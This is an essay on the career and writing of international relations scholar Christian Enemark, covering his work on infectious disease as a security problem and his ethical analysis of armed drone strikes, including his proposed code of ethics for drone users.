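# Christian Enemark: his career and his writing on disease, drones and military AI

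## Training, posts and grants, from Sydney to Southampton

Christian Enemark is a scholar of international relations at the University of Southampton in England. He has written on infectious disease as a security problem, the ethics of armed drones and, most recently, artificial intelligence and human-like robots in war. People read him mainly for his argument that killing by drone sometimes falls outside what moral philosophers and soldiers have traditionally meant by war, so the old rules for judging war are not always enough to decide whether it is right.

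The University of Southampton lists Enemark as the sole author of four books. Two are about disease, *Disease and Security* (2007) and *Biosecurity Dilemmas* (2017), and two are about drones, *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013) and *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023). His work moved roughly from disease to drones to military AI, though he was still publishing on disease four years after his first drone book.

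### Sydney and Canberra

Enemark studied government and law at the University of Sydney, then did policy work at the New South Wales parliament and in the state's Attorney General's Department. In February 2003 he began a PhD at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra on an Australian Postgraduate Award, a scholarship for research students. Robert Ayson supervised him. These details come from the author's note in his monograph *Disease Security in Northeast Asia* (2004), which he published about a year into the doctorate.

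Enemark was based at ANU's Strategic and Defence Studies Centre, where he learned to write about epidemics among colleagues who usually studied armies and alliances. The centre dates from 1966, and for its first two decades it was the only academic centre in Australia devoted to strategic and defence research, as Thatcher and Ball recall in *A National Asset* (2006). It published his work on disease in a monograph series that also covered Australian defence policy, missile defence and transnational crime.

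The thesis widened as he worked on it. In October 2003 the centre published Enemark's 62-page working paper, *Biological Weapons*, and the author's note gave his tentative thesis title as "Biological Weapons and Security in East Asia". Six months later the title was "Disease Security in East Asia". The finished dissertation, *Disease and security in East Asia*, has the subtitle "nature's plagues and biological weapons", which puts natural epidemics first. SARS was probably a major reason for the change. The disease spread through the region in the first months of his candidature, and the 2004 monograph opens at a security conference in Singapore where thermal cameras checked the delegates for fever while, he complained, the discussion overlooked infectious disease.

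Enemark probably received his doctorate in 2005 or 2006. He was still "Mr Enemark" in April 2004, but by August 2006 the centre's editorial board included "Dr Christian Enemark", and a biographical note from September 2006 describes his dissertation as recent.

That note, at the end of Enemark's *Preventing Accidental Disease Outbreaks* (2006), also records his first known academic post, Lecturer in Global Security at the University of New South Wales, on its campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. In 2007 he joined the University of Sydney, where he was a lecturer in the Centre for International Security Studies. According to a notice for *Law in the Time of Anthrax* (2009), a seminar he gave there, the foreign minister had appointed him to the National Consultative Committee on International Security Issues, and he was an associate investigator in a national research centre on policing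 and security. Potter, Sintchenko and Enemark's *Biosecurity and infectious diseases* (2010) still gives Sydney as his address.

After his doctorate, Enemark held visiting fellowships at two ANU units, the John Curtin School of Medical Research and the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, the first while he was employed by Sydney. He later took a job at ANU. In October 2011 a public health newsletter carried his article on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and the byline in Gilbert, Muscatello and Enemark's *Are we ready for the next biothreat* (2011) describes him as an associate professor at ANU's National Security College. His Southampton biography lists the fellowships but not this post.

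### The National Centre for Biosecurity

Alongside his teaching posts, Enemark helped to run a research centre. In September 2006 he was deputy director of a Centre for Biosecurity in ANU's College of Medicine and Health Sciences. The publisher's biography for his *Disease and Security* lists him as deputy director of the "National Centre for Biosecurity" at ANU, apparently the same body. Enemark uses "biosecurity" to mean protecting populations against infectious disease through security policy, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

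By 2008 the centre was a joint venture between ANU and the University of Sydney, and Enemark, who had since changed universities, ran the Sydney side. He gave his title as Director (Sydney), and *Australia fights bioterrorism risk*, a report on the opening in the newspaper The National, calls him co-director.

According to the report, the centre would work on biological warfare, natural outbreaks, the theft or misuse of research on micro-organisms, and synthetic biology, in which scientists can build a living virus or bacterium from scratch. Much of its work would focus on 22 germs and poisons that the Australian government regarded as "agents of concern", including anthrax, plague, smallpox and botulinum toxin. The plan at the launch, which may have been optimistic, was for fifty academics to give politicians "independent and fearless advice".

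Enemark spoke to the newspaper of "biology losing its innocence", but he said the likelihood of a biological attack was still very hard to assess, and that some people thought terrorists would get more impact from an attack everyone could see.

In 2009 Australia was introducing rules on who could hold, handle, transfer and dispose of dangerous biological agents. Enemark's seminar that March dealt with why such rules are hard to write, since the laboratory work that might help an attacker is also the work doctors need to treat the disease.

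### The grant that brought in ethics

The Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder of university research, supported Enemark's next project from 2009 to 2013 (grant DP0987012). He worked on it with Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist now at Monash University. The project was originally planned to last three years.

The University of Southampton describes the project's main innovation as combining security analysis with ethical inquiry. People who treat a disease as a security matter usually start from political priorities without systematically asking whether those priorities are right. Ethicists examine that question, and much of their work concerns conflicts of values, such as the rights of a quarantined patient against the safety of everyone else. Enemark and Selgelid wanted to know when a government is ethically justified in treating disease as a security threat. One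 result was a book they edited together, *Ethics and Security Aspects of Infectious Disease Control*, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs dates to 2012.

His first book on drones appeared the following year. He was a specialist in germ weapons, but by then he had spent several years on a funded project about the ethics of security policy, and the same ethical question applied to drones.

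### Aberystwyth and Southampton

By the time his drone book came out, Enemark had moved to Wales. The publisher's note lists him as a Reader, a British rank just below professor, in the Department of International Politics at Aberystwyth University. His full title was Reader in Global Health and International Politics. He won New Staff Member of the Year in Aberystwyth's student-led teaching awards for 2014, so he had presumably not been there long.

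Enemark was at Southampton by 2017, when he won a students' union award as the most engaging lecturer in the social sciences. By January 2018 he was Professor of International Relations there. He teaches the ethics of war and the politics of global health.

### DRONETHICS: the money, the team and the timetable

On 3 January 2018 the University of Southampton announced the largest grant of Enemark's career so far (*Research into the ethics of drone violence receives major EU funding boost*, 2018). The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder for research that academics propose themselves, awarded Consolidator Grant 771082 to the project "Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence: Toward a Comprehensive Governance Framework", or DRONETHICS.

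Consolidator Grants are for mid-career researchers, who need a strong scientific record and between seven and twelve years of experience after the PhD. Enemark, with a doctorate from about 2006, was near the top of that range. Applicants can be of any age or nationality, but they must do the work at an organisation in an associated country or an EU member state, which Britain still was when Enemark won his grant. The ERC pays up to €2 million over a maximum of five years, and most of it goes on salaries because the scheme is meant to let a researcher build up a team.

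The ERC awarded Enemark €1,359,348. *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence*, the European Commission's public record of the grant on CORDIS, gives the same figure for the project's total cost, so the ERC paid for all of it. The round's 329 grants were worth €630 million in total, an average of about €1.9 million each. Enemark's was smaller than average, as one would expect of a project that needed people and travel but no laboratory.

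The team was Enemark and two postdoctoral researchers, Lindsay Clark and Thompson Chengeta. The postdoctoral posts began in December 2018 and February 2019. The team divided the work by kind of violence. Enemark took the general theory, drone strikes as war, and drone strikes as law enforcement. One of the postdoctoral researchers led the study of "tele-intimate" violence, the project's name for killing by operators who see the victim in detail by video from very far away. The other led the study of violence "devolved" to AI, where software takes over selecting the target and firing.

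The project planned to combine international relations, moral philosophy and computer science. Its final report on CORDIS omits computer science from the disciplines and adds international law and gender studies. The team still meant to examine the moral arguments that AI engineers make, and it recruited people for interviews using a procedure that a university ethics committee had approved. But the project's work on AI is best read as ethics and law by people who study weapons from the outside.

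The project's first workshop, "Governing Drone Violence: Concepts, Moralities, and Rules", brought fourteen participants from six countries to Southampton in July 2019. Enemark edited a selection of their papers into a nine-chapter volume, *Ethics of Drone Strikes*, published in January 2021. He wrote the fourth chapter, which PRIO's *Book review* places in the dispute over whether lethal strikes count as war or law enforcement. The second workshop, in London in March 2022, focused on policy, and representatives of non-governmental organisations came to discuss a code of ethics for armed drones.

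The 2018 announcement spoke of four years. In the event the last reporting period closed on 30 June 2023. By then the team had sent 25 manuscripts to publishers:

| | Articles | Chapters | Books, written or edited | Other papers | Conferences, workshops and other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemark | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 49 |
| Researcher on tele-intimate violence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Researcher on violence devolved to AI | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
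| Whole project | 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 85 |

The table counts submissions rather than publications, so it measures effort more than results. Enemark wrote or edited about half of the submissions, and the work on AI produced three times as many manuscripts as the work on drone operators.

### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

While DRONETHICS was still running, Enemark joined a second large project centred on AI. From 2020 to 2024 he was a co-investigator of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, funded by UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funding body, under grant EP/V00784X/1. Unlike DRONETHICS, which he led, the Hub was led by someone else. His current book project, for Oxford University Press, is about military robots with human characteristics.

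### Two principles from the just war tradition

DRONETHICS began from the premise that drone violence does not always fall within the just war framework, the traditional set of moral tests for going to war (it must be a last resort, for instance) and for fighting it. Discrimination requires that force be aimed only at legitimate targets, never at civilians. Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the good sought. Suppose a drone crew finds a shed where enemy fighters keep their rockets, with a family living next door. Discrimination allows the crew to aim at the shed but not at the family, even if killing the family would frighten the fighters into giving up. If the blast would also bring down the house, proportionality requires the crew to weigh the family's lives against what destroying the rockets would achieve. Destroying a stockpile about to be launched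 at a town might justify killing them, but destroying two old rockets that nobody is likely to fire would not.

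## Infectious disease as a security problem

In his 2004 monograph *Disease Security in Northeast Asia*, Enemark argued that governments should treat some infectious diseases as security threats, whether the germs come from an enemy state, a terrorist or nature. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a security matter to win it the urgency, attention and money that governments usually keep for military threats. Enemark at first advocated securitising disease, but by 2017 he was writing mostly about what can go wrong when governments do it.

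### The "intolerable burden"

Enemark's 2004 monograph defines a disease as a security threat when it imposes an "intolerable burden" on a society. He proposed measuring the burden by the number of people infected and killed, and by the disruption and instability that come with the disease. This threshold keeps the category small by excluding illnesses not caused by micro-organisms, as well as mild infections such as the common cold, since every society tolerates some sickness.

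SARS, the severe pneumonia that spread from China in 2003, shows why the threshold is hard to apply. In May of that year Caballero-Anthony (2003), in *SARS*, counted 7,864 cases and 642 deaths in 28 countries. About 8 per cent of the known patients had died, a frightening rate, but the total was far below the toll of tuberculosis or AIDS. The crisis ended after nine months with close to 900 deaths, and it cost Asia-Pacific economies an estimated $40 billion, according to a US Pacific Air Forces report, PACAF's *Global health security an emerging issue*. SARS killed relatively few people but caused very large disruption, and the 2004 definition has no rule for combining the two.

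Enemark revised the test in *Disease and Security* (2007), conceding that the point at which a burden becomes intolerable is "largely a matter of political judgement" and may vary from country to country. As a general model, he proposed that governments securitise diseases that inspire particular dread and so disrupt a society out of proportion to the illness and death they cause, a test that SARS easily meets.

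AIDS had its own chapter in 2004, but Enemark left it out of the 2007 framework, partly because other scholars had already covered it and partly because its long incubation and the ways it spreads make it a poor model for other diseases. He criticised the political scientist Jeremy Youde for drawing very broad lessons about health and security from AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa alone.

His 2006 article on bird flu, *Pandemic Pending*, explains his reasoning more fully. AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria kill many people, but slowly and in familiar ways. An influenza pandemic would be fast and unfamiliar, and it could wipe out economic gains and damage trust in government much as a war does. This reasoning explains well what alarms governments, but it is a weaker guide to what they should spend money on, because a disease can gain priority just by being frightening.

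### Why germ weapons belong with epidemics

Security analysts tend to class biological weapons with nuclear and chemical ones as "weapons of mass destruction". Enemark thought this was bad science and led to bad policy. He gave his reasons most fully in *Health Security Challenges* (2007), an article for Australian policy-makers. He argued that mass killing is inherent in a nuclear weapon but only possible with a biological one. The harm from a biological weapon depends on which germ the attacker releases and how much of it, the method, the weather, and how soon doctors step in.

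A biological attack also takes effect more slowly than a nuclear or chemical one, whose worst effects are immediate. Germs incubate for days or weeks, so there may be no scene for an emergency squad to rush to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in the early 1990s, and its attempts came to light only years later, when members stood trial.

Controls designed for nuclear weapons also work badly on germs. Many ingredients of a nuclear programme are highly specialised, but a scientist can grow a biological agent from a tiny sample. Even if customs officers seized a sample, it might be on its way to a diagnostic laboratory. Enemark therefore expected little from the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement among governments, including Australia's, to stop weapons shipments by sea, air and land.

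If someone had deliberately released the SARS virus in Toronto in 2003, patients would have needed the same care as in a natural outbreak. Doctors would have seen a few cases of unexplained pneumonia, and a laboratory would have had to identify the virus while hospitals isolated the sick and health officials traced their contacts. The police would also have had to find the culprit and worry about a second release.

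For this reason Enemark preferred what he called "dual use" responses, which work against both deliberate and natural outbreaks. The two main ones are disease surveillance, to catch outbreaks early, and public health systems with enough spare laboratories, beds and staff to cope with a surge. The 2004 monograph also covers military options such as tactical response units, the threat of nuclear retaliation and strikes on weapons stocks, but most of these are useless against a natural epidemic. Nobody can say how likely a biological attack is, but money spent on public health does some good even if no attack comes. This is probably the best argument in his early work, because it holds whether the bioterrorist threat is large or small.

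Enemark also used SARS as an example of disease control and defence competing for the same people. In April 2003 Canada's health minister suggested that military medical staff could relieve Toronto's hospitals. The armed forces replied that they were already short of physicians. They were also preparing for a major deployment to Afghanistan. Enemark pointed out that if the outbreak had worsened and the units had sent their medics to Toronto, those units could not have gone overseas.

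### The case for the security label

Enemark argued in 2004 that even if public health is the answer to infectious disease, talking about security helps to motivate governments. They had historically shown more enthusiasm for their own security than for humanitarian causes, so anyone who wanted them to act had to appeal to the national interest. "Altruism seldom motivates as much as pragmatism," he wrote. He expected some commentators to object that security talk pushes the humanitarian reasons for fighting disease into the background. He did not deny it, but wrote that the loss of life was huge and that humanitarian feeling had not been enough to deal with it.

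Australian aid gives this some support. From July 2006 the government committed an extra $100 million over four years to fight pandemics and emerging diseases in the Asia-Pacific region, and Enemark defended such spending as a way for Australia to protect itself. Australia funded other countries' health care out of self-interest, but the money was for diseases that might reach Australia. A donor who reasons this way has little reason to spend on an illness that won't spread abroad. Enemark's 2004 reply shows that the security label can raise money, but he did not answer the part of the objection about where the money goes.

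### Leaky laboratories

Dual-use responses need laboratories, where accidents can happen. The third part of Enemark's 2007 book covers pathogen research, after parts on natural plagues and biological weapons. In *Preventing Accidental Disease Outbreaks* (2006), he warned that laboratory safety in East Asia was falling dangerously behind the growth of the biotechnology industry. He wrote that it would be "tragically ironic" if a leak from a laboratory started an epidemic.

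The region did need more laboratories. In Hanoi in 2005, blood tests for bird flu could take up to a week, and some patients were dead before the results came back. But after the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in three separate accidents:

- In Singapore in September 2003, a medical student caught SARS after the virus contaminated samples of West Nile virus in a university laboratory. He recovered and infected nobody.
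- In Taiwan that December, a military researcher sprayed a spill with alcohol, waited ten minutes and opened the chamber to clean it up. He then flew to a conference in Singapore before he fell ill. Officials quarantined ninety of his contacts, but he had not passed the virus on.
- In Beijing in spring 2004, staff moved a batch of supposedly inactivated virus into an ordinary laboratory, but the detergents meant to inactivate it had not worked. Two students caught SARS. Eight people fell ill in all, and one student's mother, who had nursed her, died.

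The Beijing institute's 270 employees went into quarantine along with more than 700 other people, days before a holiday when millions would travel. Enemark also cited a 2006 survey of 300 scientists in 16 Asian countries, in which nearly two-thirds of those working on SARS, avian influenza or Japanese encephalitis used a lower level of containment than the guidelines call for. In Japan, which he counted among the region's best regulated countries, 58 of the 114 facilities that held anthrax or multidrug-resistant tuberculosis had no manual for handling them.

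He still called pathogen research essential, and he proposed stricter rules and better training. But the accidents complicated the 2004 argument, because a measure meant to protect people from disease could also start an outbreak.

### Ethics comes in

Enemark had written about ethical questions before the grant he shared with Michael Selgelid. In the 2007 article he asked who should get influenza vaccine first when there is too little for everyone. Australia planned to save as many lives as possible, starting with people at high risk of exposure who provided essential services. Two American bioethicists, Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer, wanted to favour the young, so that each person has a chance to live through every stage of life. Enemark thought that keeping society functioning was particularly important from a security perspective, but he noted that the list of "essential" workers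 soon becomes alarmingly long. He wanted the government to debate the question publicly before a pandemic came. He also wrote that a government which securitises a health issue has a duty to ensure that its emergency measures are scientifically sound as well as politically acceptable.

Two years later, Enemark (2009) was more worried. He wrote in *Is Pandemic Flu a Security Threat?* that calling influenza a security threat might improve public health resources, but might also lead to responses that are "ineffective, counterproductive and/or unjust". For instance, states that each looked after their own security might not cooperate well enough to resist the disease in the long run. In *The Role of the Biological Weapons Convention in Disease Surveillance and Response* (2010), he concluded that securitisation "cuts both ways". He thought it useful to consider biological weapons alongside natural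 outbreaks, but counterproductive to make the World Health Organization take on a security role.

The publisher's summary of Selgelid and Enemark's 2012 volume, *Ethics and Security Aspects of Infectious Disease Control*, repeats the worry about ineffective and unjust measures almost word for word. The book also covers AIDS again, in a chapter the two editors wrote together. Enemark's own chapter, "Filth and Failure", is presumably the one that compares Zimbabwe's cholera outbreak of 2008–09 with the experience of nineteenth-century Europe.

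### The four dilemmas

By 2017, the side effects of treating disease as a security threat had become Enemark's main subject. *Biosecurity Dilemmas* (Enemark, 2017) is organised around four dilemmas that arise when fear leads people to treat diseases this way. It considers six dreaded diseases: pandemic influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, smallpox, Ebola, plague and anthrax.

**Protect or proliferate.** A state that wants to defend itself against anthrax has to study it. Its scientists grow the bacteria and perhaps test how the spores travel through air, to learn what a detector must pick up. A rival state cannot easily tell whether this work is defensive, so it starts its own. The first state takes that as proof of bad intentions, and both end up better able to make a weapon. Enemark borrowed the idea from John Herz's "security dilemma", in which states make themselves less safe by arming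 against each other out of mutual fear. The dilemma also has a domestic version, because a bigger biodefence programme gives more people access to germs they could misuse.

His main example was the United States, which runs the world's largest biodefence programme and has made other states suspicious by investigating how an attacker might use biotechnology. He wanted states to limit themselves to biodefence work that others would be unlikely to see as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

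Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the book for *Science*, thought he had criticised the wrong country. In the passage that Adalja (2018) quotes in *Controversies & False Alternatives*, she calls the American programme largely transparent and asks for more scrutiny of Russia, which is less open and has long flouted the rules. Her complaint affects the book's argument as well as its balance, because openness can calm a rival who has misread a defensive programme but does much less about one who is cheating.

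**Secure or stifle.** The difficulty he had raised about laboratory rules in his 2009 seminar also applies to export and publication controls, which can hold back a cure as well as an attacker. In 2001 scientists published a method for engineering a poxvirus that could defeat a vaccine. Smallpox is also caused by a poxvirus, so the paper might help someone trying to make smallpox vaccine-proof. But vaccine researchers could also learn from it what they might one day have to deal with, and secrecy would have kept the method from them as well as from an attacker.

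**Remedy or overkill.** Emergency measures such as social distancing and border controls can themselves be dangerous. A government that fears Ebola might close its border to everyone from an affected country. That could keep out an infected traveller, but it could also delay doctors and supplies going to the outbreak and give people a reason to lie about where they have been.

Money and effort devoted to a dreaded disease may be taken from a common one. Pandemic influenza is the best documented case. Kamradt-Scott and McInnes (2012), in *The securitisation of pandemic influenza*, note that for much of the twentieth century it was recognised as a threat to health but not to security. That changed around the turn of the millennium. The 2009 pandemic was far milder than planners had expected. By then, according to *The Chronicle of a Disease Foretold*, developing countries with different priorities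 had been urged to put substantial resources into pandemic planning. This is a stronger form of the old objection about crowding out, because it is patients with other diseases who lose.

Enemark answered the last dilemma with a "dual-benefit" test, under which every civilian biodefence project should also protect people against natural disease. In 2004 he had recommended dual-use responses as the most promising kind, and the test made that preference a requirement.

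Adalja, an American infectious disease physician, rejected it outright. He argued that government exists to protect individual rights against force and fraud, so defending people from a biological attack is police work, like defending them from bullets and bombs. He thought nobody should have to justify that defence by its effect on seasonal flu or HIV. He agreed that biodefence often helps ordinary medicine but did not think it had to.

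Adalja's argument depends on a very narrow view of what governments are for, so a reader who thinks the state should also pay for hospitals need not accept it. A better objection is that a strict reading of the test would seem to rule out a smallpox vaccine, because the disease no longer occurs in nature, even though a release would be catastrophic. Enemark's defenders could reply that benefits are hard to foresee, since a vaccine developed against smallpox later proved useful against mpox, a related disease that spreads naturally.

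### Whether he grew more wary

Enemark framed the problem differently in 2017 than in 2004. In 2004 he treated disease as the threat and the security label as a way to get governments to act. By 2017 he thought the label also needed scrutiny. He gave the humanitarian objection a few sentences in the 2004 introduction, but he organised the 2017 book around the costs of securitisation. Part of the difference may be the audience, since he first wrote for strategists who ignored disease and later for people who already took it seriously.

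The reviews support this reading. Youde, whose work Enemark had criticised ten years earlier, praised *Biosecurity Dilemmas* for adding a strong ethical dimension to the debate on securitising health. His comment is an endorsement on the publisher's page, where praise is expected. Adalja, who had no reason to flatter, complained that Enemark subordinated security too much to public health.

But Enemark never stopped framing infectious disease as a security problem. In October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, he told a British parliamentary inquiry that this framing can rally powers and resources but can also do more harm than good. Enemark (2020) wrote in *Biosecurity policy challenges* that the government's 2018 strategy had recognised the danger of stifling research but had not prepared for the problem of how to control an outbreak without excessive harm to society. He wanted the next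 strategy to plan for the damage its own measures might do.

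## The ethics of armed drones

Enemark took up drones while he was still working on disease. In *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War*, Enemark (2013) asked what happens to the morality of war when one side can kill without being in danger. According to the publisher's description, there had been relatively little debate about risk-free killing, in the United States or elsewhere. Routledge published the book on 22 August 2013 with a copyright date of 2014, so other scholars often cite it as Enemark (2014).

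### Killing without risk

By then the United States had been carrying out drone strikes for more than a decade. Crews in America flew Predator and Reaper aircraft over distant countries by satellite link, watched people on video and fired missiles at them. Enemark saw this as part of a shift towards "post-heroic" war, in which a government relies on air power so that it loses few of its own people.

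He thought the shift made it harder to say why killing in war is different from other killing. Soldiers are allowed to kill enemies who have done them no personal wrong, and one traditional explanation is that each side endangers the other, so both are defending themselves. That explanation doesn't apply to a drone crew thousands of miles from a man who cannot hurt them. The philosopher Paul Kahn had raised a similar worry about the 1999 air war over Kosovo and called it the "paradox of riskless warfare".

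Enemark's other concern was military virtue. Armies honour soldiers for courage in the face of danger, but a drone operator in an office faces none. He stopped short of calling operators cowards. The Lowy Institute's *Are drone pilots warriors* calls him "more circumspect" than writers who find something cowardly in remote killing.

Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think this kind of argument takes too narrow a view of courage. Soldiers often fear disgrace, or letting their comrades down, more than they fear death, and they train partly to overcome those fears. Rebera and Wood also point out that some drone crews are in danger. In Afghanistan, crews at forward bases could come under mortar fire, and Ukrainian drone pilots near the front risk death almost constantly.

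A bigger problem for the argument about mutual danger is that defending other people can justify killing, just as defending oneself can. If a drone crew kills a gunman who is about to fire on a platoon, the crew is safe but the platoon is not. So the killer's own safety cannot be enough to make a strike wrong. Enemark's worry is much more persuasive when nobody is in immediate danger, such as when a crew kills a suspected militant who is asleep in a village far from any fighting. Ten years later he wrote roughly this distinction into a code of ethics.

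### Deciding what kind of violence it is

In a 2014 article, *Drones, Risk, and Perpetual Force*, Enemark considered whether some drone strikes might be neither war nor law enforcement. He suggested the term *vis perpetua*, or perpetual force, for strikes that a government uses to manage risk and intends to continue indefinitely.

In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) argues that people should settle what kind of violence a strike is before they judge it, because the usual labels already imply a moral judgment. Calling a killing an "assassination" condemns it, while calling it "war" makes it somewhat more respectable, since wars can be just. The label also determines whom the state may kill. In war, soldiers may kill an enemy combatant because of his status, even if he is doing nothing threatening at the time, but police may use force against someone only because of what that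 person is doing or has done.

Enemark sorts drone violence into the kinds that his DRONETHICS team had studied: warfare, law enforcement (either policing or punishment), tele-intimate violence and violence devolved to AI. These can overlap, so a single strike may be both an act of war and a tele-intimate killing, because "tele-intimate" describes the operator's experience, not the state's purpose.

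Some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, hold that the same morality governs killing in war and in peace. For McMahan, whether a killing is justified depends on who is in the right, as it does when a pedestrian fights off a robber. Enemark replies that in war both sides claim to be in the right, and nobody can examine each combatant's moral standing. This is a good practical reason for separate rules in war, but it doesn't refute McMahan, who could accept that it is hard to establish who is in the right and still say that this is what matters.

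### The killing of Qasem Soleimani

The book opens with the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, which shows how much the label matters. On 3 January 2020 an American Reaper fired two missiles at a vehicle near Baghdad airport, killing him, four other Iranian officers and five members of an Iraqi force. Enemark notes that no state had previously used an armed drone against a senior official of another state on the territory of a third.

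If the strike on Soleimani was warfare, he was a lawful kind of target because he was a general. The United States would not have had to show that he was about to attack anyone, but it would still have had to show that resorting to war was just and that the harm to the others in the convoy was not excessive. However, neither the United States nor Iran seemed to think they were at war.

The strike is much harder to justify as law enforcement, which would require that it was meant to stop an imminent threat. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, insisted there was one, but the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he had seen no specific evidence that American embassies were in jeopardy. The attorney general, William Barr, called imminence "something of a red herring".

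President Trump said the strike would also "deliver American justice". If it was punishment, officials had imposed a death sentence without a trial, and the same missiles killed nine other people whom no court had convicted either. Enemark calls this sort of killing "administrative execution". He doesn't think the answer is simply to have judges approve the strikes, and he regards judicial approval as morally risky in itself.

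Agnès Callamard, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, reported on the strike that killed Soleimani in August 2020. She concluded that human rights law still applied and that the United States had arbitrarily violated his right to life, though she accepted that some drone strikes raise "genuine uncertainty" about their justification. American officials spoke first of a threat, as soldiers or police might, and then of past crimes, as a court might, but the strike did not meet the standards of either policing or punishment.

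### "Grey" violence

Enemark calls a strike "grey" when it is hard to classify as either war or law enforcement. His main example is Pakistan, where American drones were constantly present for years. The United States intended the threat of strikes to stop militants from organising, but everyone living under the drones faced that threat. In *Enduring Problem of Grey Drone Violence*, he argues that such an open-ended deployment is difficult to see as a war, so just war principles are not enough to judge it.

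Enemark considers three other descriptions, "force short of war", terrorism and imperialism, and finds none suitable. His own term is "quasi-imperialistic" violence. The term is less useful than his account of how governments gain from confusion about which rules apply. A government can choose the looser rules and give itself the benefit of the doubt, although people under the drones may die if it is wrong.

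He had already proposed a response to this in his chapter of *Ethics of Drone Strikes*, on the "personality strikes" in which the United States has since 2002 killed particular people it identified as terrorists. He called them "wild justice", the kind of punishment people expect where the rule of law is weak. He wrote that when it is uncertain whether a strike is part of a war, one should assume it is not, which makes arbitrary killing less likely. In the same book, Max Brookman-Byrne similarly concluded that human rights law should govern American strikes in Yemen and Somalia. Chantal Lavallée, who reviewed the volume for PRIO, found its chapters "rich, innovative and complementary".

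A government that follows this advice when it really is at war will let some enemies go whom it could lawfully have killed. Enemark probably accepts this because the opposite mistake kills people who had a right to live.

### Moral injury

The chapter on tele-intimate violence is about the drone operators who do the killing. An operator may study a man through a powerful camera, kill him, and then see what the missile did. Enemark thinks this can cause moral injury, the lasting harm people suffer when they become convinced they have done something seriously wrong. It comes from conscience rather than fear, so an operator who was never in danger can suffer it. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark proposed judging drone violence partly by this effect on operators.

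Robert Sparrow, another philosopher who writes on drones, doubts that video conveys enough of a person's humanity for an operator to feel real compassion. A 2023 case from Ukraine, recounted by Rebera and Wood, is some evidence against this. Ukrainian pilots used drones to chase a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, along a trench until he raised his hands and pleaded. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, their officers conferred, and a drone led him to Ukrainian lines. One pilot said he had felt sorry for Anitin even though he was an enemy. If an operator can feel sorry for someone he sees on a screen, he can presumably also feel guilt.

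In his 2013 book on drones, Enemark treated the operators' safety as the moral problem, but in his second he also sees them as possible victims of moral injury. This danger does not restore the mutual risk he had found missing. Killing the man on the ground would not protect the operator from moral injury, so the danger of it gives the operator no right to kill him.

### A code for drone users

Until 2015 only Israel, Britain and the United States had used armed drones. By March 2023 the British organisation Drone Wars counted 19 states that had carried out strikes with them. In 2016, 53 countries had signed a declaration that drones could be misused and that they would keep discussing "responsible" use, but they made little progress on what that meant. Enemark (2023), in *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics*, offered eight principles to fill the gap:

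1. **Binary Classification:** use armed drones only in armed conflict or for law enforcement.
2. **Human Agency:** keep people in meaningful control of selecting and firing at targets.
3. **Operator Discretion:** let an operator reasonably refuse to fire, even at an authorised target.
4. **Urgent Other-Defence:** use armed drones only to protect people who face an immediate threat of death or serious injury.
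5. **High Transparency:** disclose where, why and how the drones are used, and with what effects, as far as operational security allows.
6. **Combined Arms:** in armed conflict, deploy armed drones only alongside troops, crewed ships or crewed aircraft.
7. **Equal Assessor:** in policing, use an armed drone only if its operator can judge a threat as well as an armed officer at the scene could.
8. **Graduated Response:** in policing, use a drone's lethal weapon only against a serious threat, and only when gentler measures have failed or would fail.

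Enemark's answer to grey violence is Binary Classification. He wants states to use armed drones only in conflict zones abroad or for law enforcement at home, so that it is always clear which law applies. This would have ruled out the Soleimani strike and the long campaign in Pakistan. The weakness of this proposal is that governments classify their own actions. A government that claims to be fighting terrorists on a battlefield without borders can say it is complying wherever it fires, unless it also accepts Enemark's advice to assume there is no war when the case is doubtful.

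Urgent Other-Defence is stricter than the laws of war. In late 2019 France carried out its first drone strike, in Mali, to support French commandos under attack by gunmen on motorbikes. A strike like that easily meets the standard, but killing a man because he might one day plan an attack, or to punish him for a past one, does not. Enemark observes that many operators prefer protective missions and take pride in them because they can see whose lives they are saving.

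Read literally, the principle also forbids much ordinary warfare. A drone crew would not be allowed to destroy an ammunition depot that the enemy will need next month, though a bomber crew would. Enemark's reasons are about hunting individuals, and they don't explain why a commander should have to risk a pilot to hit the depot.

Combined Arms extends Enemark's worry about riskless killing from soldiers' virtue, his concern in 2013, to governments' judgement. Leaders may attack another country too readily if they can do so without endangering any of their own people, so he wants some of those people to remain exposed. He seems right about the temptation, but the principle will restrain leaders only if the people they send are in real danger, and a government could meet it by sending a crewed aircraft to circle well out of the enemy's reach.

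Enemark accepts that a voluntary code has no legal force, but argues that it is quicker and easier to agree than a treaty and may lead to better law later. Police forces, campaign groups and individual operators can also adopt it without waiting for states. He presented the code to military readers in the Royal Australian Air Force's *A Code of Ethics for Drone Users*. In *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* (Enemark, 2023), he restated five of the principles for armed forces, arguing that obeying the law is only the minimum.

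This reply is reasonable about speed but less convincing about individual operators, because Operator Discretion is worth little until an employer formally allows people to refuse. An operator who adopts the code without their employer's backing and then refuses an order may be punished. The governments that most need restraining also have the least reason to adopt it.

### One-way drones and the war in Ukraine

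Both the book and the code define an armed drone as reusable, so they leave out one-way attack, or "kamikaze", drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Enemark excluded these to keep his inquiry focused, but the decision looks like a bigger limitation in 2026 than it did when he made it.

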